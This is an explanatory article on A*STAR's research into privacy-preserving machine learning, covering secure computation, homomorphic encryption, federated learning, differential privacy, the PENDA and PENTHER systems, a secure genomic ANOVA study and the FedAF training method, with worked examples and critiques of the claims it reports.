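# A*STAR's research on privacy-preserving machine learning and federated learning

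## What A*STAR is and the methods its privacy researchers use

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to analyse data or train a model on it without exposing the records of the people it describes. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), Singapore's lead public-sector research agency, works on it in several of its computing groups, and much of this work starts from problems in health care.

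In a typical problem, one hospital holds patients' genomes and another holds the same patients' diagnoses. Together they could estimate how much certain genetic variants raise the risk of a disease, but neither may hand over its patient records. Benjamin Tan, an A*STAR scientist, gave a very similar example in a sponsored article in Inside Precision Medicine. In a common variation, both hospitals hold the same kind of record about different patients, and each has too few records to train a good model alone.

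The traditional answer is a trusted third party that collects both datasets under contract. ITU's *FHE-based data collaboration in machine learning* (2023), a technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, points out that such a party may leak the data, on purpose or by accident, and that collaborators in different countries may have no third party they both trust. If the hospitals do have one, it may be all they need. At a panel reported in DPEX Network's *Operationalising Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) from Theory to Scale* (2026), Yap Ghim Eng of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, advised organisations to try ordinary access controls, smaller datasets or a trusted intermediary before any cryptographic method.

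### The agency and its groups

Until mid-2026, two A*STAR institutes did most of this research. At the Institute for Infocomm Research (I²R), the cybersecurity group worked mainly on encryption, though A*STAR's *Cybersecurity* page also lists differential privacy, secure multi-party computation, federated learning and trusted execution environments among the group's subjects. The Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC) worked on federated learning, including a training method called FedAF.

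I²R also ran the Fides programme, which aims to spread privacy-preserving technology to industry through research partnerships, according to Benjamin Tan's speaker biography for PMWC, a precision-medicine conference. In June 2022, Fides held a workshop with Singapore's Ministry of Health and asked participants to submit use cases beforehand as candidates for proof-of-concept projects. A*STAR's *Accelerating AI and Digital Health Innovation* (2022) lists the workshop's topics: joint analysis with untrusted parties, including those abroad; genomes and medical images, which can identify a patient even with the name removed; and protection of sensitive data when a hospital trains or uses an outside model.

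In *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade*, a speech given as A*STAR's chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan (2025) announced that the two institutes would merge to bring data, AI and computing "under one roof". The merged body, the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), began operations on 1 July 2026, and A*STAR now uses the new name when referring to both institutes' earlier projects. Privacy is less prominent in IAIC's description of itself than it was in I²R's. On A*STAR's *Research Capabilities* page, the description of IAIC's Safety & Security group focuses on testing AI systems for weaknesses and on AI-driven cyber defence, and mentions privacy only in connection with autonomous systems such as drones and robots. Privacy research continues, however. At the panel that DPEX Network reported on in August 2026, Benjamin Tan appeared as an IAIC scientist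 and described a current project on medical images.

A*STAR set up the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR) in 2022 for basic AI research aimed at practical use. CFAR was not part of the merger and still operates under its own name; its *News* page on A*STAR's website has items as recent as 11 November 2026. One of its four research pillars is "Ethical and Trustworthy AI". None is specifically about privacy, but an A*STAR job advertisement for the centre lists a project on privacy-preserving data sharing for cloud services.

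### Computing on records that nobody else can read

**Secure multi-party computation (MPC)** lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The simplest version uses secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random-looking pieces. Suppose two hospitals want to know their total number of patients with some condition. Hospital A has 120 and hospital B has 80. They do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits.

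1. A splits 120 into 853 and 267, which add up to 1,120 and so to 120. It keeps 853 and sends 267 to B.
2. B splits 80 into 668 and 412. It keeps 668 and sends 412 to A.
3. A adds the pieces it holds and gets 265. B does the same and gets 935.
4. They exchange these subtotals, which add up to 1,200, and so to 200.

B can't learn anything about A's count from the piece it received, 267, because A chose the split at random. Multiplication requires more complex protocols and more messages, which slow the computation. Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang (2026), in *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of 87 studies, put the slowdown for deep learning at 10 to more than 100 times. Most MPC tools also assume that every party follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn about the others' data from what it receives.

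In the example, Hospital A can subtract its own count of 120 from the result of 200 and learn B's count, even though the protocol worked correctly. ITU's report distinguishes two properties. *Input data protection* means that nobody except its provider sees a party's data, or any intermediate result, while the computation runs. *Output data protection* means that the published result does not leak the data behind it. A method can provide one without the other, and MPC protects only inputs. ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends output protection for anyone who publishes anonymous statistics or shares results with a large group.

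**Homomorphic encryption (HE)** also protects inputs, by allowing arithmetic on data that stay encrypted. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying an encrypted 120 by an encrypted 80 produces an encrypted 200, and all three numbers stay hidden from the computer doing the multiplication. Paillier supports only addition of the underlying values. "Somewhat" homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, but only up to a limit, because each operation adds noise to the ciphertext and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt. Fully homomorphic encryption removes the limit with a step called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise so that the calculation can continue.

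In a collaboration, anyone who holds the whole secret key can decrypt everything, so ITU's workflow divides it among the hospitals. They jointly generate one public key, and each keeps its own share of the secret key. Each hospital encrypts its records and sends them to an outside computer, which calculates on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer. Each hospital then partially decrypts the answer, and only combining these partial decryptions reveals the result. A*STAR's *PENTHER* (2024) describes an I²R system that follows this pattern and reveals a result only if every contributor takes part.

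HE hides the data from the outside computer but not the final answer from its recipient. Ay and colleagues report that using a finished model under HE is 10 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computation, and they regard training under encryption as largely impractical. That judgement fits deep networks better than simple models. According to ITU, iDASH, an annual competition in genomic privacy, has set the task of training a logistic regression on encrypted data. Neural networks are harder because common components such as the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) are neither additions nor multiplications, so programmers have to substitute polynomials that approximate them, which often reduces accuracy.

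**Trusted execution environments (TEEs)** rely on hardware. A TEE is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator, and even its operating system, should be unable to read. The processor decrypts the data inside this area and works on them at close to normal speed, which makes large files manageable. The project that Benjamin Tan described on the 2026 panel uses TEEs in the cloud to process whole-slide images, the very large scans of tissue samples that pathologists examine. Before sending anything, a hospital can ask for remote attestation, a signed statement from the processor of what code it is running. The hospital must still trust the hardware. Ay and colleagues warn of failures in attestation and of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use.

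The choice between MPC and a TEE often depends on whether the data may leave the organisation that holds it. The *Privacy Enhancing Technology Adoption Guide* is a consultation draft from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which runs a sandbox for pilot projects with these methods. It recommends a TEE as the cheaper option if two organisations are willing to upload their data to a secure environment, and MPC if each must process its data locally.

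### Training one model in several places

**Federated learning** trains one model across several data owners, called clients, who share updates or summaries instead of raw records. A server usually sends every client the current model. Each client trains it on its own records and returns the changed version. The server then combines the versions, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

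Federated averaging, the standard way to combine them, is a weighted mean. If client *k* has *n*ₖ records and returns parameters *w*ₖ, and the clients have *n* records altogether, the new shared model is

w = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

where *K* is the number of clients. Hospitals with 100 and 300 records get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If training leaves some parameter at 2.0 in the smaller hospital and 4.0 in the larger, the shared model receives 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 4.0 = 3.5.

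These weights make sense because, if each hospital takes a single training step on all its records, the weighted mean is exactly what one step on the pooled records would have produced. However, clients normally take many steps between exchanges to reduce communication, and the match is then no longer exact. When hospitals have different patients or scanners, their copies of the model diverge during training, and the average may not work well for any of them. Ay and colleagues identify such differences between hospitals as the main weakness of federated averaging.

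The formula also requires all clients to record the same features about different people, which is called horizontal federated learning. The hospitals with genomes on one side and diagnoses on the other need vertical federated learning, in which clients hold different features about the same people. They must first match the records that belong to the same person. According to A*STAR, I²R's PENDA system does this using encrypted identifiers.

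Federated learning keeps raw records from the server and the other clients, but a record can be recovered from an update. When an update is computed from a single patient, the change to each weight in a neural network's first layer is the patient's value for one input multiplied by an error term, and the change to the layer's bias (a constant that the layer adds) is the error term alone. Dividing the weight's change by the bias's change gives the patient's value. Averaging over many patients and many steps makes the values harder to recover, and Ay and colleagues accept that the attacks work less well in realistic deployments, though they do not consider the risk eliminated. IMDA likewise cautions in its guide that federated learning does not guarantee privacy on its own.

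A common remedy is secure aggregation, which uses MPC so that the server sees only the combined update. This helps a good deal when there are many clients, but with only two, it protects them from the server and not from each other. The smaller hospital in the example knows the average, the weights and its own 2.0, so it can calculate the other's 4.0.

### Limiting what a result gives away

**Differential privacy** addresses the output. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a published result, and the way to meet it is to add random noise. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

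Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero and ε is 1, including one patient's record can make any result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. A result that had a 10% chance without the record may have at most a 27% chance with it. An observer who is initially 50% sure that a certain patient is in the data can be at most about 73% sure after seeing the result. Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn, and the limit depends on ε. IMDA's guide therefore goes too far when it says that differential privacy ensures that a person's presence "cannot be inferred".

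The factor e^ε rises quickly with ε. Ay and colleagues report that biomedical researchers often aim for an ε of 2 or less, while consumer applications may use 5 to 10. The factor is 7.4 at ε = 2, 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. These are worst-case bounds, and real leakage may be far smaller, but at ε = 10 the guarantee alone provides very little protection. Privacy loss also adds up across releases, so two results at ε = 1 can reach a total of ε = 2.

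The δ term allows a small probability of exceeding the bound. It needs to be very small because a procedure that picks one record out of 10,000 at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. The usual advice is therefore to set δ well below one divided by the number of records. IMDA refers adopters who want to check differential privacy claims to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST.

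Noise distorts results more for small groups than for large ones. To publish a count at ε = 1, a hospital can add noise that typically shifts it by one or two. This barely affects a count of 400, but a count of three patients with a rare disease may become one or five. The same pattern appears in model training, where the usual technique caps each record's influence on an update and then adds noise to the total. Ay and colleagues cite a federated breast-cancer model that reached 96.1% accuracy at an ε of about 1.9, against 96.0% for a model trained on pooled data without noise. For rare-disease classification, they report losses of 8–12%. The breast-cancer data were balanced and the settings carefully tuned, so the rare-disease figure is the safer guide for a hospital with few cases.

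The "global" and "local" forms of differential privacy differ in who adds the noise. In the global form, a trusted aggregator collects the raw records and then adds noise, but the two hospitals cannot share raw records. In the local form, each contributor adds noise before sharing anything, which makes the result less accurate. Combining differential privacy with MPC or federated learning is one way to avoid choosing between sharing raw records and losing accuracy.

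**Synthetic data** are artificial records that a model generates to resemble a real dataset statistically. A hospital can share them with outside researchers instead of the original records. Ay and colleagues argue that a generator that has memorised an unusual patient may produce a near copy. IMDA's guide, by contrast, credits fully synthetic data with "the strongest privacy protection" because they have no direct link to real people. Ay and colleagues have the stronger argument, because nothing in the generation process limits memorisation unless the developer trains the generator with differential privacy. A hospital should at least test the records for resemblance to real patients before releasing them.

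**Machine unlearning** removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a patient may withdraw consent after a developer has trained a model on the patient's scan. The goal is the model that the developer would have obtained by training without the scan, but most methods only approximate it. Unlearning protects the patient from people who use the new model, but it doesn't change existing copies of the old one. Someone who has both versions can compare them for clues about the removed data.

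### Which method for which task

| Task | Suitable methods | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a joint statistic while records stay on site | MPC | The result, and whatever follows from it |
| Have an outside computer process records it must not read | HE for simple calculations, a TEE for heavy ones | The result; with a TEE, also anything that leaks through the hardware |
| Train a model on similar records at several sites | Federated learning with secure aggregation | Traces of records in the combined updates and the finished model |
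| Publish statistics or release a model | Differential privacy | An amount that ε and δ limit |
| Give outsiders a dataset to work with | Synthetic data, tested before release | Unusual patients whom the generator has memorised |
| Take a person's data out of a trained model | Machine unlearning | Earlier copies of the model |

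## Linking and analysing encrypted records held by different organisations

Two hospitals that hold different data about the same patients must match their records before they can analyse the data together. If they encrypted every identity number with a shared key and sent the results to a server, the server could find the duplicates, but so could anyone who intercepted the files, because the same number would always produce the same ciphertext.

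### PENDA: matching records without decrypting them

I²R's PENDA (Privacy ENhanced Data Aggregator) hides the duplicates from everyone except the server. *Homomorphic Exclusive-or Operation Enhance Secure Searching on Cloud Storage* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2014) proposed a method for searching encrypted cloud storage, and *PENDA* (2022) applies the idea to joining tables from several organisations.

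In the version that A*STAR's *Cloud Data Privacy with Homomorphic Encryption* describes, the organisations share two secrets. One is a key for AES, a standard cipher. The other is a permutation *P*, a fixed rule for reordering 64 bits. An organisation encrypts an identifier in three steps:

1. It applies AES, which always gives the same 128 bits for the same identifier. Call the two halves *L* and *R*.
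2. It generates 64 random bits, *S*, and reorders them to get *P*(*S*). Together these form a random pad with a hidden structure.
3. It combines the two by XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ, and sends *L* ⊕ *S* and *R* ⊕ *P*(*S*).

The server holds *P* but not the AES key. It compares two ciphertexts by XORing them. If they come from the same identifier, *L* and *R* cancel and only the pads remain. Reordering bits before XORing them gives the same result as reordering them afterwards, so *P*(*S*) ⊕ *P*(*S*′) = *P*(*S* ⊕ *S*′). The right half of the result is therefore the left half reordered by *P*.

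A toy version with four-bit halves, in which *P* moves the first bit to the end, shows the test at work:

| | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| AES output for the identifier | 1010 | 0110 |
| First pad | 1100 | 1001 |
| First ciphertext | 0110 | 1111 |
| Second pad | 0111 | 1110 |
| Second ciphertext | 1101 | 1000 |
| XOR of the two ciphertexts | 1011 | 0111 |

Moving the first bit of 1011 to the end gives 0111, so the server reports a match. Two different identifiers would match by chance about once in 16 tries in this example, and about once in 2⁶⁴ with halves of the real length. A*STAR's patent, *Method and system for generating/decrypting ciphertext*, relies on the same property of XOR but derives the permutation from the encrypted data, so it varies between records.

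PENDA is fast because it uses only AES and simple bit operations. I²R won the Personal Data Protection Challenge 2016 with a system built on PENDA. According to A*STAR, that system encrypted 50,000 identifiers a second and merged a million records from each of three organisations in under a minute.

Whoever runs the server can still match records despite the random pads. Anyone with *P* can reorder the left half of a single ciphertext and XOR it with the right half, which cancels the pad and leaves *P*(*L*) ⊕ *R*. This value is always the same for a given identifier, and both ciphertexts in the table give 0011. The operator therefore has a permanent pseudonym for each person and can see how often that person appears and in whose files. Some of this is unavoidable, because a server that merges records has to match them. But A*STAR's statement that randomised queries stop third parties from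 identifying access patterns is true only of third parties without the permutation.

Turning a pseudonym back into an identity number requires the AES key, which every participating organisation holds. If one of them gave the key to the operator, the operator could recover the identity numbers. Singapore's identity numbers have seven digits between two letters, and the last letter is a checksum, so there are only ten million possible numbers for each first letter. At PENDA's speed, encrypting all ten million for one letter would take 200 seconds.

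PENDA also finds only exact matches, since one mistyped digit changes the whole AES output. It protects only the columns that an organisation encrypts, so if the merged table has readable columns for age, postcode and diagnosis, these may be enough to identify someone.

### PENTHER: statistics in an untrusted cloud

PENDA joins tables but does not analyse them. In PENTHER, I²R's system for statistics under HE, each contributor runs an Encryptor, which generates a public key for encrypting records, an evaluation key for computing on them and a secret key that stays with the contributor. A second component, the Analyser, computes on the encrypted records with the evaluation key, then works with every contributor's Encryptor to release the answer.

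A contributor can also withdraw permanently by deleting its secret key, which A*STAR says makes the encrypted data and results unusable to anyone. This gives the contributor more control than a contract would, but it also means that losing one key can end a study.

In April 2024 A*STAR said PENTHER could process up to ten thousand records in less than a minute, but did not specify the statistics, the hardware or the number of contributors. It had yet to add regression and machine learning.

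### A test across genomes and blood pressures

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Secure bioinformatics*, report I²R's most detailed evaluation of encrypted statistics. Researchers had used UK Biobank, a large British health database, to develop three polygenic risk scores for hypertension, each of which adds up the effects of many genetic variants. Zhou, Jin and colleagues wanted to know whether these scores are also related to blood pressure in Singapore, where most people are of Asian descent.

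The team used two Singaporean cohorts, SingHEART (relatively healthy volunteers) and ATTRaCT (patients with a history of cardiovascular disease). Within each cohort, they divided participants into fifths by risk score. They compared mean systolic blood pressure across the five groups with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), and used *t*-tests to compare the highest-risk group with the lowest and the middle ones.

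The Singapore study was difficult because one party held the genetic scores and another held the blood pressures. Neither could calculate even one group's mean alone, so the study had to combine the individual values under encryption. When hospitals hold the same kinds of record about different patients, each can do most of the calculation on its own unencrypted data. In *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021), each hospital calculates locally and encrypts only its intermediate results.

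ANOVA asks whether group means differ by more than the spread within the groups would lead one to expect. For *N* people in *K* groups, it calculates

F = [B / (K − 1)] ÷ [W / (N − K)]

where *B* adds up the squared distances of each person's group mean from the overall mean, and *W* adds up the squared distances of each person's value from their own group mean. The secure version works like this:

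1. The parties find the people they have in common through private set intersection, a protocol that reveals which people appear in both datasets and nothing about the rest.
2. They set up a joint public key and a divided secret key.
3. The genomic party writes a list of ones and zeros for each group, with a one for every member. The other party has a list of blood pressures in the same order. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry under HE and adding up the products gives the group's encrypted total.
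4. HE has no direct way to divide. The parties therefore convert the encrypted sums into secret shares and use MPC for the divisions that lead to *F*.
5. They look up the nearest P-value (the probability of an *F* at least this large if the groups did not really differ) in a prepared table, while *F* stays in secret shares.

Suppose there are four participants, two in the first group with readings of 120 and 130, and two in the second with readings of 140 and 150. The first group's list, 1, 1, 0, 0, selects its two readings, which total 250 and have a mean of 125. The second group's mean is 145 and the overall mean is 135. *B* is then 4 × 10² = 400 and *W* is 4 × 5² = 100, so *F* = (400 / 1) ÷ (100 / 2) = 8. The exact P-value is 0.106, but the table gives 0.1.

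The split between HE and MPC makes sense because HE can process long lists with little communication, while MPC is better suited to a few awkward operations on short ones. *sfkit*, a toolkit for genomic studies, already included a workflow, SF-GWAS, that combines the two. *Achieving GWAS with homomorphic encryption* (Sim, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier genome-wide study that I²R researchers ran under HE alone. Zhou and colleagues add a practical way to handle data that are split both by patient and by type of record, and their method lets the parties obtain a P-value without first revealing *F*.

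They also combined the two cohorts in a meta-analysis of people with hypertension. They measured the difference in blood pressure between the highest and lowest genetic risk groups, separately for men and women in each cohort, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two of the three scores, PGS000957 and PGS000958, showed a clearer relationship with blood pressure, especially in men. Zhou and colleagues interpreted the overall results as further evidence that scores developed on mostly European populations transfer poorly to other groups.

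### How far the accuracy and speed figures go

The reported accuracy of over 99.9% measures how closely the results match the same calculation on unencrypted data, not how well the genetic scores predict hypertension. The test statistics and the pooled results of the meta-analysis were identical to those calculated on unencrypted data.

The P-values are coarser because the table has steps of 0.001 up to 0.01, steps of 0.01 up to 0.1 and steps of 0.1 above that. P-values of 0.046 and 0.054 would both come out as 0.05, although they are on opposite sides of the most common threshold for significance. The table is too coarse for genome-wide studies, which usually require a P-value below 0.00000005. Zhou and colleagues point out that a finer table would fix this. The parties could also agree to reveal *F* itself, from which anyone can calculate the exact P-value.

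On simulated data, the secure ANOVA took 65 seconds for 9,000 samples at three sites and 115 seconds for 192,000 samples at six. The time less than doubled for 21 times as much data mainly because of packing, which lets one ciphertext hold 16,384 values and one operation act on all of them at once. A site with 3,000 samples fills less than a fifth of a ciphertext, but processing it takes as long as processing a full one. A site with 16,000 samples still needs only one ciphertext, and a site with 32,000 needs two, which the processor can handle in parallel. The researchers tested only these three sizes per site, so the running time grew slowly partly because the smallest test left most of a ciphertext unused. Unused space also affects their comparison with a system that used only MPC. That system's running time rose with the number of samples while theirs stayed constant, but the largest test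 had 3,202 samples, which fit easily into one ciphertext.

Adding organisations increases the running time more than adding patients does. Doubling the number of parties doubled the time spent on secure multi-party computation (MPC), even on a local network with a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and two 38-core processors in each machine. MPC requires the parties to exchange many messages, so it would probably take longer between hospitals in different countries.

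The paper is inconsistent about its largest test. One passage describes one to three parties and a maximum of 96,000 samples, while the results and a figure caption give six parties and 192,000 samples. The larger number is probably right, because the smallest test in the results already has three sites, which fits a comparison of three sites with six. But even 192,000 is too few to call the test "comparable in scale to the UK Biobank", which has about half a million participants. Ay and colleagues report a much closer match with SF-GWAS, which was run on 409,547 UK Biobank participants.

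Zhou and colleagues ran the MPC part in semi-honest mode, which makes the usual assumption that every party follows the protocol. That may be reasonable for hospitals that have signed an agreement and have reputations to lose, but it is less reasonable for companies that compete with each other. Encryption also cannot be used to detect whether a party has entered false data, such as false blood pressures.

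The system is still practical for a researcher who would otherwise wait months for permission to pool the data. An ordinary ANOVA takes two minutes, compared with well under a second on readable data. The running time matters more for analyses that repeat a test millions of times, and the system built by Froelicher and colleagues is a better guide to these. It completed a genome-wide study of 20,000 patients and four million variants in under five hours, although each hospital held complete records, which is an easier split to handle.

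### Why encryption does not replace differential privacy

Zhou and colleagues argue against using trusted execution environments or differential privacy. They raise the usual doubt about whether the hardware behind trusted execution environments can be trusted, which is fair. Their case against differential privacy is weaker. They object that its noise reduces accuracy and that, unlike HE and MPC, it "does not fully eliminate the risk of information leakage".

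HE and MPC, however, protect only the inputs, and an exact result reveals more than a noisy one. Suppose the mean blood pressure of a group of 100 people is 130.0. One person joins, and when the parties run the analysis again, the mean is 130.3. Even if both calculations were perfectly encrypted, anyone who knows the two means and the group size can work out that the newcomer's blood pressure is 101 × 130.3 − 100 × 130.0 = 160.3.

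The meta-analysis has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues say that it keeps each study's own results private and reveals only the pooled ones. In the simpler of their two statistical models, the pooled effect is

g = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the effects in two studies and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ reflect their precision. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 / √(w₁ + w₂) on either side. Say the published effect is 0.32, with an interval from 0.124 to 0.516. The half-width is 0.196, so the weights must add up to 100. If the first study knows that its own effect is 0.2 and its own weight 40, it can work out that the other's weight is 60 and that its effect is (0.32 × 100 − 0.2 × 40) / 60 = 0.4. The parties can prevent this by keeping each study's own result hidden even from that study, or by including more studies, but encrypting the calculation is not enough.

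How much noise harms accuracy depends on where it is added and how many people are in the group. Froelicher and colleagues criticise methods that add noise to every intermediate result, because this can make the final result useless. They point out that if encryption already protects the intermediate results, it is enough to add noise to the final one. For example, if blood pressure readings are capped to between 80 and 200, changing one record in a group of 1,000 people can shift the mean by at most 0.12. At ε = 1, the noise is typically about that size and hardly matters. In a group of 20 it is about 6, which could hide a real difference. Zhou and colleagues divided their participants by cohort, sex, hypertension and genetic risk into 40 groups for each score. Noise would distort the results most in the smallest groups, but an exact mean would also reveal the most about each member of those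 groups.

For statistics, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Strength | Weakness | Protects the released result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE | Sums and products over long lists, with little communication | Division and comparison | No |
| MPC | Division, comparison and table look-up | Slows down with more data and more parties | No |
| TEE | Almost any calculation, at close to normal speed | Depends on the hardware | No |
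| Differential privacy | Limits what a result reveals about any one person | Inaccurate for small groups | Yes, to the degree that ε and δ set |

A study that will publish mean values for many small groups needs differential privacy or a minimum group size, regardless of which of the other three methods it uses. If only a few trusted researchers will see a single P-value, encryption alone may well be enough.

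### Predictions on encrypted data

With the same encryption, a hospital can send a scan to an outside company's model and receive a prediction without the company seeing either. *Towards the AlexNet Moment for Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Jin and colleagues, 2018) describes an early I²R system of this kind, which used graphics processors to run a neural network on encrypted images. The network squared its intermediate values to avoid functions that HE cannot compute. It recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy in 5.16 seconds (the abstract gives 3.16), while CryptoNets, an earlier system, took 570 seconds. On small colour photographs, it took 304 seconds and was only 77.55% accurate.

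Each ciphertext held the same pixel from thousands of images, so the system could process a batch of more than 8,000 images in the same time as one. This suits a hospital with a large backlog better than a doctor waiting for one result. *CaRENets* (2019), also from A*STAR, packed images into ciphertexts more compactly to detect abnormalities in high-resolution retinal images. Its method was 4 to 5 times faster than the best earlier methods and used memory 45 to 46 times more efficiently.

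*Privacy-Preserving Collective Learning With Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) describes encrypted gradient descent, the standard training method, as infeasible and instead proposes a protocol for securely sharing clinical time series. I²R's later work on prediction has moved towards genomes. Sim, Zhou and colleagues (2023) classified strains of the COVID-19 virus in *CoVnita, an end-to-end privacy-preserving framework for SARS-CoV-2 classification*. In *An End-to-end Privacy Framework for Predicting Cancer Outcomes*, Sim and Zhou (2024) turned to patients' DNA, which needs more protection because fewer than 80 independent genetic markers can be enough to re-identify someone. Their abstract describes how to use prediction models securely but gives no accuracy or running time.

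Other groups have since applied encrypted prediction to much larger kinds of model. *MOAI* (2026), from a joint laboratory of Ant International and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, runs transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, without exchanging messages during the calculation. *Cachemir* (2026) applies fully homomorphic encryption to language models that generate text.

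## Training a model across organisations and removing data from it later

Hospitals often want to make predictions about new patients, which requires a model and not just a joint statistic. They usually train the model by federated averaging, which works well when their data are similar.

### Client drift

When the data differ, training moves each hospital's copy of the model towards the parameters that best fit that hospital's data. Researchers call this client drift. For example, two hospitals with equally many records might train a model with a single parameter, *w*. Training lowers a measure of error called the loss, which is *w*² for hospital A and 4(*w* − 10)² for hospital B. The combined loss is lowest at *w* = 8, where it is 80. But if each hospital trains until its own loss is as low as possible, A returns 0, B returns 10, and the server averages them to 5, where the combined loss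 is 125. Further rounds don't help, because A and B return 0 and 10 again.

Hospitals may differ in which diagnoses they see (label skew) or in how the same diagnosis looks on their scanners (feature skew). With label skew, training at a hospital that sees almost no fractures can erase most of what the shared model had learned about them.

Many proposed remedies keep the averaging but constrain how clients train. FedProx, for example, penalises a client's copy for moving far from the shared model. Other remedies change how the server combines the copies, but no rule is best everywhere. In *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026) compared widely used rules on image data and found that their effectiveness depended on the dataset and on how it was divided.

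### FedAF: sending synthetic images instead of models

IHPC's answer was to stop averaging models. In FedAF, which Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *An Aggregation-Free Federated Learning for Tackling Data Heterogeneity*, introduced, clients send small sets of synthetic images, called condensed data, and only the server trains the model. One round works as follows:

1. Each client downloads the current model and runs it on its real images. For each class of image, it averages the model's logits (raw scores, before the model turns them into probabilities). The server averages these across clients and sends the result back.
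2. Each client makes a fixed number of synthetic images per class. It starts from averages of randomly chosen real images and then adjusts the pixels to reduce the client loss below.
3. The client sends the server these images and a "soft label" for each class, which is its average logits converted into probabilities.
4. The server trains the model on everyone's synthetic images, using the server loss below.

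The client loss is

L_client = Σ_c ‖μ_c(real) − μ_c(syn)‖² + λ₁ · Σ_c SWD(u_c, v_c)

For each class *c*, the first term compares the average features that the network extracts from the client's real and synthetic images. The second compares the average logits of the synthetic images, *u*, with those of all clients' real images, *v*. SWD is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ₁ sets how much weight the other clients' data get. The aim is for the network to extract similar features from the client's synthetic and real images, while the synthetic images stay close to other clients' data for the same class.

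The server loss is

L_server = CE(w, S) + λ₂ · ½ [KL(R‖T) + KL(T‖R)]

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for misclassifying images, applied here to the condensed images *S*. *R* contains the clients' averaged soft labels, *T* contains the model's own soft labels for the condensed images, and KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The server therefore trains the model to classify the condensed images correctly and to give them probabilities similar to those it gave the real images.

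The server trains the model on synthetic records that represent all the clients' data at once, so it doesn't have to reconcile copies of the model that have drifted apart. In the example above, it could find a value close to 8 if the synthetic records represented the real ones well.

### How much FedAF gains

Wang and colleagues simulated ten clients by dividing three public collections of small images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Fashion-MNIST) among them. Smaller values of a parameter, α, made the division more unequal. The upload sizes they report imply that a client had images from roughly one and a half of CIFAR10's ten classes at α = 0.02 and from three at α = 0.1. Each client made 50 synthetic images per class. The percentages below, from *An Aggregation Free Federated Learning for Tackling Data Heterogeneity*, are the best accuracy within 20 rounds, averaged over three runs.

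| Method | CIFAR10, α = 0.02 | CIFAR10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR100, α = 0.02 | CIFAR100, α = 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.02 | Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 39.71 | 56.15 | 30.80 | 39.97 | 56.50 | 82.19 |
| FedProx | 36.46 | 58.54 | 30.82 | 40.45 | 60.38 | 81.56 |
| FedBN | 36.53 | 57.67 | 29.73 | 39.84 | 58.26 | 77.33 |
| MOON | 33.32 | 57.62 | 33.41 | 40.24 | 51.33 | 81.61 |
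| FedDyn | 45.73 | 59.97 | 35.01 | 41.81 | 69.79 | 84.73 |
| FedGen | 36.61 | 58.17 | 29.20 | 40.23 | 61.44 | 82.29 |
| FedDM | 60.28 | 64.88 | 44.15 | 47.05 | 85.36 | 86.65 |
| FedAF | 65.15 | 69.11 | 48.71 | 50.61 | 87.53 | 87.91 |

FedAF came first in every column. The paper's main claim for CIFAR10 is an improvement of up to 25.44% in accuracy and 80% in convergence speed over "state-of-the-art methods". The accuracy figure is the gap, in percentage points, between FedAF and plain federated averaging, the oldest method in the table. FedDM is a fairer comparison because it also sends condensed data, and FedAF beat it by 4.87 points. Most of the gain over averaging therefore comes from sending condensed data, which FedDM already did.

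FedAF needed 3 rounds of communication to reach 60% accuracy, 80% fewer than the 15 that FedDM needed. The 80% figure doesn't measure computing time, though. In every round, each FedAF client takes 1,000 steps to adjust its synthetic images and the server makes 500 passes over them.

Removing either of FedAF's two additions, the peer term in the client loss or the soft-label term in the server loss, lowered accuracy by only about one point at α = 0.02. Wang and colleagues treat FedDM as FedAF without either addition, but the two systems also randomise the model differently before condensing. This difference may explain some of FedAF's lead over FedDM, since mixing a little randomness into FedAF's model raised accuracy from 64.92% to 66.97% in a ten-round test.

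The DomainNet test is more informative for hospitals, because different scanners can produce different-looking images of the same disease. In the test, six clients held pictures of the same ten kinds of object, each in a different style, such as sketches or paintings. FedAF had the best average accuracy, 54.68%, against 52.62% for FedDM and 47.95% for FedDyn. But on infographics FedDyn scored 60.03% and FedAF 47.05%, so a client with unusual data might have been better off with FedDyn's averaging.

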